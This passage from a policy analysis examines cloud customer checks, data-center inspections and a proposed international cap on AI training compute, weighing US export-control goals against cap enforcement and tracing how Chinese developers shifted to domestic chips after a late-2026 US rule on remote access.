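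Inspectors would need a way to check what companies tell them. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to taxation, where employers withhold tax from wages but the tax office still audits them afterward. Customer checks, like withholding, help prevent violations. Audits of computing records and supply chains find the violations that preventive measures miss.

Scher and colleagues propose putting inspectors and cameras in data centers and measuring power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could have some of that work repeated to check the declaration. For example, an inspector could take a saved version of a model from the middle of a run, repeat the next few steps with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved version. This tests the content of a report, whereas a power meter shows only that the chips were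 busy.

Inspectors could also make some violations impractical. Training requires much faster connections between chips than serving a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. A data center that only serves models could therefore use slower connections, which would leave it unable to train large models efficiently. Inspectors would then check the cables instead of judging each customer's workload. If they had no way to verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

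For undeclared sites, the draft relies on intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the governing council, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Deliberate evasion would still be possible, for instance with some of the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken to China.

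Customer checks might be most useful before such an agreement exists. Scher and colleagues list preparations that governments could begin now, including the kind of cloud oversight that Heim and colleagues proposed. They also sketch steps toward the full agreement. In an early one, the United States and China notify each other before training runs above an agreed size and exchange confidential lists of their data centers' locations and capacities every year. To give accurate notice of these runs, each government would first need reports from its own developers and cloud providers.

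## Who supports the checks, and where their aims conflict

Many Americans who want more oversight of rented computing power are trying to keep the United States ahead of China. They may not want a training cap, because it would hold back American developers too. They can still agree with supporters of a cap that cloud providers should know their largest customers, but the two groups are more likely to disagree about what to do when a customer turns out to be Chinese. Export officials often want the provider to turn that customer away, while an inspector looking for forbidden training runs needs the customer to stay where the provider can see it.

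### The supporters and their reasons

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate on February 20 to support the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips. People from the Council on Foreign Relations, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network also signed. The signers argue that Chinese developers train models on rented American chips, and that China then uses the models for its military, intelligence work and mass surveillance. They cite a Georgetown University study of the Chinese military's AI contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. They also complain that Chinese models compete with American ones.

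The signers mention neither customer checks nor a training cap. But BIS could hardly enforce restrictions on remote access unless providers knew who their customers were.

The advocacy group FDD Action explicitly asks for the checks in its endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It also wants the government to prohibit foreign adversaries from using controlled chips remotely, which it considers crucial to American leadership in AI. It says that its broader work promotes a foreign policy that "does damage to America's adversaries". It does not mention a cap either.

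The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the bill but thinks the Senate's version is too narrow. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that this version covers customers who rent machines and run their own software, but not those who train on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies much of the software. An inspector enforcing a cap would want to close the same gap, because training on a managed platform doesn't make a model less powerful. But IAPS wants to close it to enforce export controls and doesn't mention a cap.

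*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, supports customer checks mainly as a source of information. It argues that the US government should be able to see how Chinese companies use cloud providers, "even if not to obstruct their operations". The purpose is to judge whether export controls are working and how far ahead the United States is.

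Al Ramiah and colleagues want customer checks to help stop dangerous training everywhere. One of them belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. They treat the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal as a precedent for a worldwide system in which providers refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they have not verified. They also support export controls, but would have an international council set the terms. The hawks favor the same measures, but Al Ramiah and colleagues do not endorse their goal of an American lead.

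Egan and Heim come closest to combining the two purposes. They want customer checks to make export controls more precise and to prepare for safety rules that would apply to American developers as well. They also want to preserve American leadership in cloud computing. But their threshold determines which customers a provider must check, and they do not propose a limit on training.

All these supporters agree that the government should be able to oversee large rentals of advanced chips. But none of the documents that argue for an American advantage supports a training cap, and voting for the Remote Access Security Act does not commit a senator to limiting what OpenAI may train.

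### Turning a customer away or keeping it in view

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 5,000 H100s in Osaka. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, the developer could perform 10^25 operations on them in about two months. If BIS grants a license on condition that the provider reports large training runs, officials will learn who the developer is and roughly how much computing it does. If BIS refuses, the developer might use about 6,500 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in China, which would match the H100s' theoretical performance, by ChinaTalk's estimates. The work might take longer, but no provider outside China would have a record of it.

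Egan and Heim made a similar argument in 2023, when a bill in Congress would have banned Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and cut off access, whereas a company that buys chips can keep them and combine them into a large cluster.

Egan and Heim expected that a ban would lead Chinese developers to focus on Chinese chips or find computing power elsewhere. American cloud and chip companies would lose business, and officials would lose a means of control. Egan and Heim would still require a license for large rentals to companies on the Entity List. For other Chinese customers, they recommended using the checks to learn about the risks before deciding on further restrictions.

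The United States may also gain intelligence. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that American surveillance law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan also describes cloud restrictions as leverage the United States can use only once. Using it too early would slow China a little but encourage Chinese companies to stop depending on American technology, which would weaken the threat of a cutoff when it matters more.

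These arguments are weaker if Chinese customers choose providers the United States cannot easily watch. Tan thinks they probably prefer data centers in third countries because they know Washington can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. Its median estimate is that Chinese companies rent computing power equivalent to about 1 million H100s worldwide, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. US intelligence agencies may know more, but years of open access did not give the public a reliable count. Allowing rentals does little for detection unless providers also have to report them.

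### The risk of helping a rival

Opponents of open access reply that a customer who stays also becomes more capable. ChinaTalk estimates that the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad exceeds the total from all AI chips made by Chinese companies. IAPS uses a lower rental figure, 670,000 H100s, but calculates that these rentals could still increase China's supply of advanced computing by about 60 percent in 2026. Tan reports the argument that this access gives Chinese developers the time and computing power to catch up with American ones.

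ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use most of these chips for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances, but this is probably too pessimistic. A developer can put all the chips for a run in one data center, so the distance to its engineers in Beijing hardly matters. Tan says that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

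A provider can stop an unfinished training run by cutting off the customer, but it cannot take back a model the customer has already downloaded, so this power meets only part of the objection. If states have agreed on a cap, they have accepted that others may train models below it, so a lawful Chinese run in Osaka is no more objectionable than one in Shanghai. Without a cap, American officials who allow the Osaka run in order to watch it are helping a competitor.

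The two groups may also disagree about which rentals are worth watching. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai company that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and says this is far too few to train a new frontier model. An official concerned about America's lead might therefore ignore the rental. But if each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, INF Tech could exceed a cap of 10^24 operations in about five days at 40 percent utilization.

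### Where Chinese developers went in late 2026

The first reports on the effects of BIS's November rule on remote access suggest that both sides of the argument were partly right. Chinese companies are moving toward domestic chips, and some are developing models more slowly.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which cites four people familiar with the matter. Tencent is considering moving as much as half. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026). Half of that would be more than $2 billion for Chinese suppliers.

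Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* ("The Great Migration of Chinese AI", 2026) describes a similar change among smaller developers. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, reportedly gave up a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Data centers in Inner Mongolia and other inland regions have installed Huawei chips and are preparing to take on work that Chinese companies used to do abroad.

ChinaTechNews reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without foreign computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Industry executives and analysts also expect that relying on Chinese chips could slow development.

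This evidence comes from the first few weeks of the rule, and some of it concerns plans that companies may change. Alibaba was still assessing the effects when it announced its results on November 19 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). The rule is also not the only cause. The Chinese government was already pressing technology companies to use domestic chips, Tan notes, and Alibaba had announced a powerful new chip of its own in September.

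DeepSeek, which was training in China before the rule, is an example of what an inspector might miss. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek did later-stage training of its V4-Pro model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. By ChinaTalk's conversion, those chips are equivalent to about 770 H100s, slightly more than the November rule allows a data center to rent to Chinese companies without a license. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform 10^24 operations in about 38 days.

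Restrictions on renting may help enforce a cap of 10^26 operations, because a developer with too few chips cannot easily exceed it. They help much less with a cap of 10^24, which a developer could exceed with a modest number of Chinese chips. In that case, the restrictions might mainly move the violation to a place where only the Chinese government could detect it.

### Would China accept reports collected in Washington?

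The Chinese government could require reports from data centers in China, but it would have to weigh what the United States might do with the information. Reports on Chinese customers abroad raise the same problem. If a Malaysian provider told BIS that ByteDance was training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the run might be legal under a cap of 10^26. But BIS would also learn how many chips ByteDance was using and where, and could refuse the provider's next license application, so even a company that obeyed the cap would have a reason to avoid being reported.

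After BIS announced the November rule, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying American law beyond American territory. The spokesperson was criticizing license requirements, not reports for a training cap, but requiring Malaysian companies to report Chinese customers to Washington would invite the same complaint.

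China might still accept some arrangements. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked to resolve differences through consultation. China would be more likely to accept reports that it had helped design and that also covered American developers.

The United States and China could agree to reciprocal reporting, in which each gives the other the same kind of information. If each reported only on the other's companies that rented computing within its borders, China would probably have little to report, since the largest American developers use their own chips or rent mainly from American companies. A fairer exchange would cover each country's own developers, wherever they trained. The United States would then have to tell China when OpenAI and Anthropic were training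 large models and how much computing they used. People who support customer checks to preserve America's lead would probably object. Each government could also leave out a secret project, so the other would still need some way to verify the reports.

Providers could instead send the reports to a neutral organization. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest modeling an international oversight body on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or on the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Their proposed body would register chips and inspect manufacturers, but they leave open whether governments or an international body should run the customer checks. If such a body received the providers' reports, it could keep them confidential and alert governments only when a developer appeared to exceed the cap.

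Even if a neutral organization received the records, an American provider would still hold the originals, and the US government could still use its surveillance powers to obtain information about foreign customers. China could make similar demands of Chinese providers. The organization would also depend on governments to act on its findings, and the United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips. China might therefore doubt that they would enforce the cap as strictly against American developers as against Chinese ones.

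### Reporting totals without names

Providers could reveal less by reporting how much each customer computed without naming the customer. But a developer could then split a training run among several providers, and nobody could tell that the totals came from the same customer. A single total for each country would be even less useful, because it wouldn't distinguish one large training run from thousands of small experiments. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, which at 40 percent utilization would perform nearly 10^26 operations a day in either case.

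A compromise would be to give each developer a number that every provider would use in its reports. A neutral registrar would keep the list of names and disclose a developer's name only if that developer's total across providers came close to the cap. Providers would still have to verify identities before using the numbers, or a developer could obtain several through shell companies.

Anonymous reporting would also do little to hide the largest developers, because so few companies rent on that scale. If a Malaysian provider reported an anonymous customer using 36,000 B200s, anyone who had read the news in March 2026 would suspect ByteDance. It would protect smaller companies better, but their connections would also be the hardest for an inspector to trace.

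### What the cloud companies stand to lose

Some providers may support customer checks. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft had proposed them for advanced AI before they published their own design. But they warn that the industry would probably resist any requirement that significantly reduced customers' privacy. Providers sell privacy as part of the service, and developers want to protect the secrecy of models and data on which they spend enormous sums. Egan and Heim therefore recommend relying on chip-hours and how the chips are arranged.

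Even that could be sensitive in a shared system. Amazon might have to disclose when Anthropic started a large run, which could help a competitor guess when Anthropic's next model would appear. If the report went to several governments, Amazon would also have to trust each of them to protect it. ChinaTalk calls for new ways to give the government relevant customer data without violating privacy or exposing providers to excessive legal risk, but leaves the details to lawyers and policymakers.

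Providers could also lose customers to competitors in countries with weaker rules. Common rules would reduce this problem, which is why Egan and Heim want an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. If every provider had to make the same reports, a customer could not avoid them by moving from Oracle to a company in Singapore. But a system without China would leave Chinese providers as an alternative for both foreign and Chinese customers.

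Tan expects providers to do much of the customer checking, because BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware. The cost and lost revenue could give data centers in Southeast Asia a reason to replace American chips with Chinese ones. Chinese manufacturers have few chips to export, so most operators cannot switch yet. If that changed, an operator could stop buying from Nvidia, and BIS would lose its way to make the operator report anyone.
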